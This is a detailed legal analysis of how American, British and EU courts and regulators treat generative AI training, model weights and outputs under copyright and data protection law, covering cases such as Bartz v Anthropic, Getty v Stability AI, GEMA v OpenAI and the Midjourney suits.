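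Courts disagree about whether lost licence fees count as market harm. Authors argue that an AI company that trains on their work without paying deprives them of a fee. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count this loss. Chhabria considered the argument circular, because every fair use deprives the owner of a fee for that same use. The trial court in ROSS took the opposite view. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), it found that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, even if Thomson Reuters had never trained anything on its headnotes.

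In *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, Jordan Mills (2026) reports that, on appeal, the Third Circuit said the market for licensing headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". Mills goes too far in concluding that training is unfair wherever such a market exists or is emerging, because the market is one of four fair use factors and ROSS was also selling a direct substitute. But publishers have signed many licences with AI companies since 2023, and if other appeals courts accept the Third Circuit's reasoning, each new licence will strengthen later plaintiffs' cases.

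### Pirated books and the price per work

Alsup ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, including Books3 and Library Genesis. It later bought millions of printed books, scanned them and threw away the paper originals. Alsup judged each kind of copy by what the company used it for.

Alsup found that scanning purchased books was fair use, since Anthropic had paid for each volume, replaced the paper copy with a file and did not distribute the file. He reached the opposite conclusion about the pirated files, which Anthropic had put in a central library that it meant to keep indefinitely, including books it decided not to train on. He saw nothing transformative in filling a library, which is an ordinary reason to buy books, and every download displaced a possible sale. Buying a copy of the same title later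 did not undo the original infringement. He also doubted that any developer could justify downloading from a pirate site what it could have bought.

Meta had also used pirate libraries, but Chhabria, unlike Alsup, treated the downloads as part of the training they served, so a transformative purpose could cover both. Meta had used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a downloader may also upload pieces to other people, and Chhabria left for later the authors' claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them. Under his approach, pirated books may be acceptable if they go straight into training, although their source can still weigh against the company. Under Alsup's, a developer would at least be well advised to delete them afterwards, and possibly could not defend the download at all.

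In July 2025 Alsup allowed the piracy claims to proceed as a class action, which exposed Anthropic to damages for hundreds of thousands of books. The company settled for $1.5 billion. Mills reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. The list of covered works had 482,460 entries, far fewer than seven million, because it left out duplicates and books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time. Owners must register to claim statutory damages, which are set by law and don't require proof of a loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work in ordinary cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

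| | Per work | For 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary statutory maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic therefore paid about four times the ordinary minimum per work and about 2% of the maximum. Authors receive less than $3,109 per work, since lawyers' fees come out of the fund and many writers share the rest with a publisher. Mills says that parties in later cases already cite the per-work figure as a benchmark for damages. The figure is a poor guide to what a training licence should cost, because Anthropic had won on training and was paying to end a piracy claim. The settlement leaves authors free to sue over Claude's outputs.

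Developers now also face claims over how they collect material from ordinary websites. In October 2026, a group of Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it had scraped their sites in breach of their terms of service and bypassed technical protections. American law treats circumventing such protections as a separate violation from unlawful copying, so a developer could win on fair use and still be liable for circumvention.

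### Image generators in American courts

The suits over image models began earlier than *Bartz* but have moved more slowly. In January 2023 the illustrator Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, along with Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. More artists joined later, and the plaintiffs added the video company Runway as a defendant. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims proceed, including the claim that Stability induced infringement by distributing the model. He decided only whether the artists had adequately stated their claims and left fair use for a later stage. A trial is not expected before 2027.

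Getty Images says that Stability copied more than 12 million of its photographs. Getty sued in Delaware in February 2023, spent over two years arguing about whether that court had jurisdiction, then withdrew the case and filed it again in northern California in August 2025. Getty also sued in Britain, but it dropped the training claim there for lack of evidence that the training took place in the country, so that case did not settle whether the training was lawful. Evox, which licenses photographs of cars, filed another lawsuit over training in 2026.

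Photo agencies may have a stronger position than the novelists in *Kadrey*. Their business is selling licences, and Getty also offers its own image generator, so it can point to markets for both training pictures and generated ones. A customer who needs a picture of a red car on a mountain road can license a photograph or generate one. If a court decides that both serve the same purpose, the case would look more like *ROSS*. Stability can answer that its model produces new pictures on any subject, whereas ROSS's search engine did not generate new content.

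### The European exception for text and data mining

Under EU law, the owner of a work controls its reproduction, even if it is temporary or partial, so a developer who reproduces the work needs permission or an exception. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that training may involve such reproduction. The relevant exception, in the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, covers text and data mining. The directive defines this broadly as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information, including patterns, trends and correlations.

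Article 4 of the directive lets anyone, including businesses, copy works for text and data mining on three conditions. The copier must have lawful access to the work, which presumably rules out pirate libraries. It may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, so a permanent collection like Anthropic's would be hard to defend. The rights holder must also not have opted out by reserving the right to copy the work for mining. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, which rights holders cannot opt out of.

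For material on the open internet, the directive requires an express reservation of rights in an appropriate form, such as machine-readable means. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists pages crawlers should not visit. Crawlers can read it easily, but it is attached to the site rather than the work, so a photographer whose pictures appear on an agency's site, a newspaper's site and a fan's blog controls none of those files. The directive's preamble also mentions metadata, which can be attached to a picture, and a website's terms and conditions. Those terms are meant for human readers, however, and lawyers disagree about whether plain English is machine-readable.

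That question came up in a German case against LAION, a non-profit organisation that built a public dataset of almost six billion pairs of image links and descriptions. In 2021 LAION downloaded a watermarked preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website, used software to check whether the picture matched its description, and then added the link and description to the dataset. The agency's terms prohibited automated programs from downloading its content. Kneschke sued over the download.

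The Hamburg Regional Court ruled against Kneschke in September 2024, relying on the exception for scientific research. It suggested in passing that an opt-out written in ordinary language might be enough, since modern AI can understand one. In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal and found that LAION could also rely on the general exception. It did not accept the agency's terms as a valid opt-out, because Kneschke had not shown that the technology available in 2021 could interpret them automatically. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

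On this reasoning, what counts as machine-readable changes as technology improves. The same sentence that failed in 2021 might work against a developer today, because the developer's own models can easily read contracts. The EU's AI Act supports this view by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting reservations, using state-of-the-art technology. In the Hamburg case, LAION's download was for building a dataset, so the courts did not have to decide whether a company may train a commercial image generator with it.

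### The Advocate General's view of training

Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini in what became the first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The case allowed Advocate General Maciej Szpunar to address training directly in his opinion of 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges decide, and the opinion does not bind them.

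Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He also noted that Like Company relied on a special right of press publishers that covers only online uses of their publications, and that training is not an online use.

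Szpunar discussed training anyway in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional. He first concluded that using protected works for training involves reproducing them, and he distinguished the stages before training, training itself and the finished model. He then considered the mining exception's wording, context and purpose, and found that it generally covers the copies made for training.

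The wording fits, because training a model to predict the next token means, fairly literally, finding patterns and correlations in text. Critics object that the legislators of 2019 had in mind analysis, such as searching thousands of medical papers for side effects, not products that compete with the works they were trained on.

European law has a safeguard for that concern, the three-step test. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's interests. The second and third steps resemble the fourth factor of American fair use, and a European court could in principle consider market dilution under them. Szpunar went through all three steps and found no reason to read the exception more narrowly.

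Such a system relies heavily on the opt-out, because it allows rights holders to demand payment. It is doubtful that they have the power to do so. The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. A large news group can refuse access and wait for an offer, but an illustrator who opts out will probably be left out of the dataset without receiving one.

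The EU's political institutions are divided as well. The think tank CEPA reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, insists that the mining exception covers AI training, while the European Parliament is exploring whether to make developers license the works they use. If the Court follows Szpunar's advice on the training questions, they will stay open until they come up in another case.

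## Whether a trained model contains the works and people it learned from

A developer can train a model in one country and offer its weights for download in others. Copying on American servers does not normally infringe British copyright, so an owner who wants to sue in Britain needs an infringing act that took place there, and a download may qualify. If the weights are legally a copy of the works used in training, anyone who imports or distributes them in the course of business risks infringement, even if the training was lawful where it took place. Under EU data protection law, a company that downloads weights containing personal data may take on duties towards the people concerned, even if it does not know who they are.

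The British test case is Getty's suit against Stability AI. In *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, on the legal blog IPKat, Fairhurst (2026) says that a win for Getty could make it unlawful for businesses to possess, sell or distribute models in the UK if developers had trained them without permission or another lawful excuse. Complete Music Update's *Judgement in Getty's UK lawsuit against Stability underscores growing gap* adds that other copyright owners could then have used the same argument, wherever the training took place.

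### The claim that survived the trial

Getty sued Stability in London in January 2023. It alleged that Stability had trained the first version of Stable Diffusion on 12 million of Getty's photographs, videos and illustrations, including 7.3 million copyright works, according to the law firm CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had given up most of its case. It dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It dropped the claim over infringing outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Dropping these two claims also ended its claim over database rights.

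That left secondary infringement. In Britain the term covers dealing in infringing copies, for example by importing or selling them, and so differs from the American idea of helping or inducing somebody else to infringe. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, sets out three things that Getty had to prove:

1. Somebody imported Stable Diffusion into the UK, or Stability possessed, sold or distributed it there as a business.
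2. The model is an "article" and an "infringing copy".
3. Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that it was an infringing copy.

Under the statute, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. A judge therefore has to imagine that the training took place there.

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (4 November 2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's argument that only physical objects could be articles, because the Act covers storing a work "in any medium" and was meant to protect owners as technology changed. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy of the work, and that the model's weights never had. In her view they were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

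Smith relied on an earlier case about a memory chip that held a copy of Sony's work for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case treated the chip as an infringing copy, but only while it held the data. A copy can therefore be very brief, but Smith thought there had to be one. The pictures had been on Stability's rented servers during training but never in the weights.

An expert witness supported this by comparing sizes. The LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early version of Stable Diffusion fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, roughly 64,000 times smaller. The file is too small to hold every picture, but it could still hold a few. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise training images and produce nearly identical copies of them.

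Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its pictures, and Smith saw no evidence that it had. Her finding that the weights store no copy is therefore limited to Getty's works and the case Getty argued. The owner of one of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* could bring a much stronger claim.

### Whether an infringing copy has to contain a copy

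Getty argues that the weights are an infringing copy from the moment they exist because of how they were made, whether or not the model memorised any pictures. The statutory definition depends on whether "its making" infringed copyright, and does not mention what the article contains afterwards. Stability copied Getty's pictures to make the weights, and would have infringed if it had done so in London. Getty also warned that if this argument failed, developers could avoid British copyright by copying abroad and importing the result.

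Carpmaels' *Getty v Stability AI* (2026), an article by a law firm, supports this reading. It compares training to baking a cake, which includes choosing and mixing the ingredients even though nobody can get them back out. Its second argument is that the word "also" in the rule on imports introduces a separate definition that doesn't require a copy. This argument is weak because the rule for articles made in Britain uses the same test of "making", so "also" most naturally extends that test to imports.

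The argument from the wording alone is better, but it leads to odd results. Suppose a historian writes a book abroad using illegally photocopied sources and quotes none of them. Making the photocopies was part of making the book, in the same loose sense as in the cake comparison, yet hardly anybody would call the book an infringing copy of the sources. Smith avoided this result by reading "infringing copy" together with the Act's definition of copying as reproducing a work. On that reading, an imported article must itself be a reproduction, as well as result from a process that involved making one.

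In December 2025, Smith's further ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. She called it a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Fairhurst doubts that the question is purely legal, because Smith's answer rested on complicated findings about the technology and on Getty's concessions. Carpmaels points out that Getty cannot argue on appeal that the weights store its pictures. The appeal can therefore decide only whether Getty needs to prove storage. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gave the week of 9 November 2026 for the Court of Appeal hearing, and no judgment had been reported by early December.

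Smith also made findings in case a higher court disagreed with her, and most of them favour Getty. She held that downloading the weights onto a computer in the UK counts as importing them, and that British users may have downloaded the later versions millions of times. She also found that Stability knew enough about its training data. In an internal chat from June 2022, staff predicted that people would complain about a model "trained on our copyrighted data" without payment. If Getty wins on the meaning of "infringing copy", it will have little left to prove about the later versions.

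But a win for Getty would not affect services that keep the weights abroad. Stability's own website, DreamStudio, ran the model on foreign servers and sent only pictures to British users, and Getty accepted that this did not involve importing anything. Developers could respond by withdrawing their downloads and selling access instead, which would hurt open-weight models but not affect most commercial chatbots. If Getty loses, a developer can avoid infringing British copyright by copying works abroad, as a comment published by Pinsent Masons warns, provided that the resulting model does not store or reproduce them.

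### Watermarks

Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim. It overlays the words "Getty Images" or "iStock", the name of another Getty site, on the previews it shows online. Early versions of Stable Diffusion could reproduce these marks, usually distorted, on new pictures. Smith found infringement in a few examples. These were iStock marks produced by the first generation of the model, when people used it through Stability's own services, and a Getty Images mark produced by the second. She could not tell how often this happened to real users, and called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

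Stability argued that the users had made the marks appear. The law firm Wiggin (2025) reports that Smith held the company responsible because only it had meaningful control over whether watermarks were generated. She refused Stability permission to appeal, although it could still ask the Court of Appeal directly. The contents of the weights did not matter for this claim, because trade mark infringement depends on the sign that customers see and how they are likely to understand it.

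Getty and Stability had each spent more than £7 million by December 2025, and Smith treated Stability as the overall winner when she dealt with costs, according to *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025).

### Song lyrics in Munich

One week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court decided that a model can contain a copy. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics in response to simple requests. The judges compared its answers with the originals and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. Carpmaels reports that the judges relied on scientific research in finding that training data can become embedded in a model's weights and remain retrievable.

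OpenAI objected that its models store no particular text, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court did not think this mattered, because EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and a text can be fixed in a set of numbers if a machine can turn the numbers back into words. An ordinary digital file is also unreadable until a program decodes it. The court also refused to apply the text and data mining exception, because analysing a text does not require keeping it in the finished model. OpenAI could appeal the ruling.

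The apparent conflict between the London and Munich rulings comes mostly from different evidence. GEMA showed the Munich judges that the model could output its lyrics. Getty had no comparable output showing one of its photographs and conceded that the model's weights contained none. British law also defines copying broadly, as reproducing a work "in any material form", including electronic storage, so an English judge with GEMA's evidence could well have reached the Munich result. GEMA would also have had trouble in Munich with a song that ChatGPT could not reproduce.

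Some legal disagreement probably remains. Smith described weights in general terms as learned patterns, and a later judge might take this to mean that they can never be a copy. The Munich court treats a pattern detailed enough to reproduce a song as a copy of the song. That is the better view, because copyright has never depended on how a copy is encoded. It also limits the consequences, since a model that has memorised nine songs contains only those nine and not everything else it was trained on.

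Szpunar, the Advocate General in the Gemini case, also distinguishes "the trained model in itself" from the copies made before and during training. The distinction is useful because a developer may have needed permission for the training copies even if nothing recognisable remains in the weights. But he draws it in the hypothetical part of his opinion, so it cannot settle the question for EU courts.

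### Whether weights are personal data

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, in which it argued that language models contain no personal data. On this view, the weights store only mathematical relationships between tokens, many of which are fragments of words. A fragment of a name does not identify anyone, unlike an IP address or a vehicle identification number, which can lead to a particular person. The authority knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but doubted that this could be done without disproportionate effort.

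On this view, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, so a company could use one even if its developer had broken the law in training it. People could ask for access, correction or erasure for prompts and outputs, but not for the weights.

A model can contain personal data even if no single token identifies anyone. The individual characters in a printed telephone directory identify nobody either, but the directory is full of personal data because they are in a particular order. Whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone can recover the order of the tokens from its weights. This is sometimes possible, as Subramani and colleagues showed with email addresses.

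The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It said that authorities must judge each model separately, and that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and very unlikely that users could obtain such data through their prompts, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to supply information about particular people, such as one that imitates a named person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

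The opinion also deals with companies that use a model somebody else trained unlawfully. If the model still holds personal data, they are expected to check how the developer obtained the data before they deploy the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, but it does apply to any personal data the company later processes in prompts or answers.

A later judgment makes the answer depend more on who holds the data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that data with names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A company that downloads a model's weights might argue that it is such a recipient. That would be difficult to argue if the model writes out full names and addresses, because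 the company could then identify people from the output.

Legislators have also started to address the question. A California law in force since January 2025 says that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding the holder-based approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. The same proposal would require developers who find sensitive data in a model to remove it, or to keep it out of outputs if removal takes disproportionate effort. That duty makes sense only if models can contain personal data, so the proposal is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg paper.

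### What each test requires

A copyright owner has the burden of showing that the model retained a particular work, whereas under the GDPR a developer who says that a model is anonymous has to be able to demonstrate this to a regulator.

| Test | What somebody has to show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| High Court in *Getty* | The owner: the weights have at some point held this work | Near-identical pictures generated from a caption, matched with an image in the training data |
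| Getty's argument on appeal | The owner: training copied this work, and the weights reached the UK | Dataset records or an admission, and evidence of British downloads |
| Munich court in *GEMA* | The owner: the model can reproduce this work | Long matching passages in answer to simple prompts |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | The developer: nobody is likely to obtain training data about individuals | Records of data cleaning, and results of realistic extraction attacks |
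| Hamburg paper | Nothing about the weights | Only prompts and outputs matter |

A copyright owner trying to meet the High Court's or the Munich court's test has to rule out other explanations for a match. A chatbot with web search may have looked up the lyrics, and an image generator may be copying a picture that the user uploaded. The owner should therefore test with search switched off, supply only text, and run the same prompts for comparable works published after training ended. If the model reproduces the older works but not the newer ones, memorisation is by far the most likely cause.

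A failed attempt to extract a work from a model is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Cooper and colleagues recovered far more of *Beloved* with longer prompts, so a copyright owner who tries only a few short ones may miss a book that the model contains. A developer also cannot prove that a model is anonymous with a few short prompts. The EDPB expects developers to test against known types of attack, including attempts to reconstruct training data and to find out whether a given person's record was in the dataset.

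Copyright owners also depend on what developers disclose. After the judgment, Getty complained that even well-resourced companies struggle to protect their works without stronger transparency rules (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). Output filters have different effects under copyright and data protection law. A filter that stops a chatbot from reciting a song does not address the Munich court's finding about the model, because the copy remains in the weights. Under the EDPB's test, a filter can help because it makes personal data harder to obtain through prompts. It helps far less once the developer publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

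## When a generated image or text infringes copyright

Courts judge each output separately, by comparing it with the work it allegedly copies, because what a model has memorised does not determine whether a given output is a copy. A model can copy a work from a picture that a user uploads even if its weights contain no trace of that work, and a model that has memorised thousands of pictures can still generate one that resembles none of them.

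In the United States, a claimant suing over a generated image or text must own a valid copyright in the work it allegedly copies. The claimant must also show that the output derives from that work (copying in fact) and takes enough of its protected expression (substantial similarity).

### Ownership and copying in fact

Film studios can usually prove ownership with a certificate from the US Copyright Office. American owners, including illustrators who have only posted their drawings online, must register before they can sue. The copyright must also still be in force. The earliest version of Mickey Mouse, from the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie*, lost its American protection in January 2024. Anyone may now generate him as he looked then, but not with features that Disney added in films still under copyright.

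A claimant must prove copying in fact, which means that the similarity is not a coincidence. Two photographers who independently take the same view of a bridge do not infringe each other's copyright. Claimants seldom have a witness to the copying, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features unlikely to arise by chance. With a generated picture, access normally means that the work was in the training data. It probably matters little that the user had never seen the work, because the model can reproduce it.

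Copyright may not protect the features that an output shares with the training data. A garbled Getty Images watermark on a generated picture of a footballer is good evidence that the model was trained on Getty's photographs, but the image of the footballer may not resemble any of them.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, used to require less proof of similarity when the proof of access was strong. It abandoned that rule in 2020 in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". The old rule would have made it easier to prove infringement by AI developers, because a company that has copied much of the public internet has had access to almost everything on it.

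### Substantial similarity

The Ninth Circuit uses two tests for substantial similarity, and a claimant has to pass both. The extrinsic test is an objective comparison, often made with the help of experts. The court breaks the older work into its elements and removes whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, facts and stock features that any artist would use for the subject. It compares what remains with the newer work. For a picture, the remaining elements may include the particular shapes, colours, pose and arrangement. A judge can reject a claim at this stage without a trial.

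Under the intrinsic test, the jury decides whether an ordinary, reasonable person would find the two works substantially similar in their overall concept and feel, and jury verdicts are hard to predict. In 2024 a Los Angeles jury found that a tattoo of the jazz musician Miles Davis by Kat Von D was not substantially similar to a photograph by Jeff Sedlik, although there was no doubt that she had based the tattoo on it.

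Infringement depends on how much of the older work the defendant took, regardless of any new material they added. A user who puts a protected character in front of a new background has still copied the character.

Text can infringe without repeating whole sentences, because copyright in a novel also protects its detailed plot and characters. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs. He relied on two outputs about books by George R.R. Martin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). Stein decided only that the claim was strong enough to continue. A short summary of a novel's premise should remain lawful, but the line between that and a long retelling of every major scene is unclear.

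### Characters and styles

Copyright can protect a character apart from any particular drawing or film frame. The Ninth Circuit set out its test for this in 2015 in *DC Comics v. Towle*, in which the defendant had sold replicas of the Batmobile. The character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities. It must have consistent traits and be defined clearly enough for people to recognise it whenever it appears. It must also be especially distinctive and contain some unique elements of expression. The Batmobile passed, although its design had changed over the years, because it was always a bat-like, high-tech crime-fighting car. In 2020 the same court refused protection to the Moodsters, five cartoon characters who each stood for an emotion, partly because their looks and names had changed too much between versions.

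Copyright does not protect a style. American law excludes ideas, procedures and methods, and a way of painting clouds is closer to a method than to a particular picture. If the first painter to use a technique owned it, later artists could hardly work. The line between style and protected expression is not always clear, though. In 1987 a New York judge ruled for Saul Steinberg over a film poster that imitated his *New Yorker* cover, in which Manhattan takes up most of the world. The judge called style one ingredient of expression, but the poster had also copied details of individual buildings and the whole arrangement of the view.

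Suppose a user enters "videogame, plumber" twice, and gets an anonymous plumber the first time and Nintendo's Mario the second. The user then asks for a rainy railway station in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and gets a scene that appears in none of its films.

| Step | Anonymous plumber | Mario | Ghibli-style station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in fact | Hard to prove | Easy to infer from the resemblance | The model probably learned from Ghibli pictures, but no single source is evident |
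| Extrinsic test | Overalls and a wrench are stock features | The cap, moustache, clothes and proportions match | Soft colours and painted clouds are style |
| Intrinsic test | The claim should fail before a jury sees it | A jury would probably recognise him | The claim should fail before a jury sees it |
| Likely result | No infringement | Infringement, unless fair use applies | No infringement |

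Small details could change these results. If the plumber had a red cap and a thick moustache but no letter on the cap, a jury might have to decide. If one of Ghibli's characters were waiting on the platform, the studio would have a claim over that character. An illustrator whose style is her main asset has no such claim against output that imitates only her style, however many commissions she loses to it. She would have to base her claim on the copying that took place during training.

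### Who makes the copy

A copyright owner must also show who committed the infringement. Direct infringement requires no intent or knowledge, but American courts require that the defendant was an immediate cause of the copying, which they call volitional conduct. The idea comes from a 1995 case in which a user posted Church of Scientology texts on the internet. The judge held that automatic copying by the internet provider's computers did not by itself make the provider a direct infringer. The Ninth Circuit now looks for evidence that the defendant controlled the copying beyond the general running of its system, selected the material, or instigated the copying.

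In a 2014 dissent in a television case, Justice Antonin Scalia compared a copy shop with a video-on-demand company. Customers at the copy shop choose what to photocopy, whereas the video-on-demand company chooses the films it offers. The company therefore plays a direct part in the copying when a customer gets a film from it, even though the customer pressed the button.

An image generator resembles both. Like a copy shop customer, the user starts each job, but usually supplies a written prompt rather than an original to copy. The developer chose the training pictures, and the model turns them into an output that the user cannot fully foresee. The case against the developer is strongest when a prompt such as "Superhero fight scene" produces Spider-Man, because only the company can have supplied the character. It is weaker if the user names him, and weaker still if the user uploads a picture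 of him and asks for a copy. No appeals court has yet decided how volitional conduct applies to generated images.

One district court has refused to dismiss a suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against the companies behind Hailuo, a Chinese generator. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the judge found plausible claims over both the training and the outputs, which the ruling described as "near perfect likenesses" of the studios' characters.

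### Cox v. Sony and responsibility for users

If the user makes the copy, the copyright owner can still sue the company for secondary infringement, which takes two forms. Contributory liability applies to a company that intentionally encourages or equips others to infringe. Vicarious liability applies to one that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. A company can be vicariously liable without knowing about the infringement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains, and courts have applied this form of liability to the owners of venues where musicians performed songs without permission.

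*Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 25 March, made contributory liability much harder to prove. Cox supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about subscribers sharing pirated songs. The music companies pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

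The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced infringement through specific acts of encouragement, as file-sharing companies did when they marketed their software for downloading copyrighted works. The owner can also prove it by showing that the provider tailored the service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew that customers would infringe and did too little to stop them.

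Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, because the music companies could not prove that it meant to help the pirates. But she objected to limiting contributory liability to those two routes. She gave the example of a customer who says he needs a new internet connection because his last provider cut him off for piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider can sell him one without risk. The legal scholar Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the decision appears to reject the lower courts' standard of knowledge plus a material contribution.

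AI companies soon benefited from the ruling. News publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the claims that depended on material contribution, and Judge Stein refused to let *The New York Times* and the *Daily News* add a new contributory infringement claim against Microsoft, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The earlier ruling does not help a company that makes the infringing copies itself, so the dispute over volitional conduct has become more important. It also does not change vicarious liability.

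### Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. Midjourney

The suits against Midjourney are testing most of these rules. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney over characters including Superman, Batman and Bugs Bunny, three months after Disney and Universal filed their own suit. Judge John Kronstadt in Los Angeles consolidated the two cases in November 2025.

The side-by-side pictures in both complaints let a judge compare the characters feature by feature. Some prompts name a character, while others ask for "screencaps" of a film and return close matches to particular frames, as *Warner Bros. sues Midjourney to stop AI knockoffs of Batman, Scooby-Doo* describes. The resemblance is probably the easiest part of the case for the studios, because Spider-Man and Batman are at least as distinctive as the Batmobile and a close match to a film frame would be hard to explain as coincidence. The difficult issues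 are fair use and who made the pictures.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the studios' fallback claim is that Midjourney is liable for its subscribers' copying because it can leave the studios' works out of its training data and can control what subscribers' prompts produce.

Midjourney filed a motion on the contributory claim in July 2026. Relying on *Cox*, it argued that a service is not liable merely because some users exploit it, and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answered in August that their complaints are full of allegations of intent and that the motion ignores vicarious liability, according to the summary of their brief in MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney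 replied that the studios had relied on unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties.

The studios cannot plausibly call Midjourney a service tailored to infringement, because people also use it to make many lawful pictures. Universal and Disney lost a similar argument when they sued Sony over the Betamax video recorder, a case that Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* compares with this one. An inducement claim is more promising. If the studios can prove that Midjourney uses subscribers' infringing pictures to attract customers, that looks a lot like advertising an infringing use. Midjourney denies this, saying there is no evidence that it displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

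The studios also point out that Midjourney already blocks nudity and gore and could block their characters in the same way. After *Cox*, a failure to filter cannot establish contributory liability by itself. But it is useful evidence for the vicarious claim, because one of that claim's two requirements is the ability to stop infringement. A lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government thought filters would make Midjourney look more like the maker of a video recorder and less like a file-sharing company. The lawyer also thought Midjourney does not want filters because its users like recognisable characters.

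The other requirement for vicarious liability is direct profit. An appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because it charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online. Midjourney also sells subscriptions, so it can make a similar argument. The studios can reply that in California it is enough if infringing material draws customers, and that some people may well subscribe to Midjourney to make pictures of Batman, even though hardly anyone buys an internet connection for one pirated song. Disney was itself the defendant in a Ninth Circuit vicarious liability case over a contractor's use of facial-capture technology on *Beauty and the Beast*. The law firm Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Cautionary Note for Studios in the AI Age* warns that the opinion may create new difficulties for studios and technology companies.

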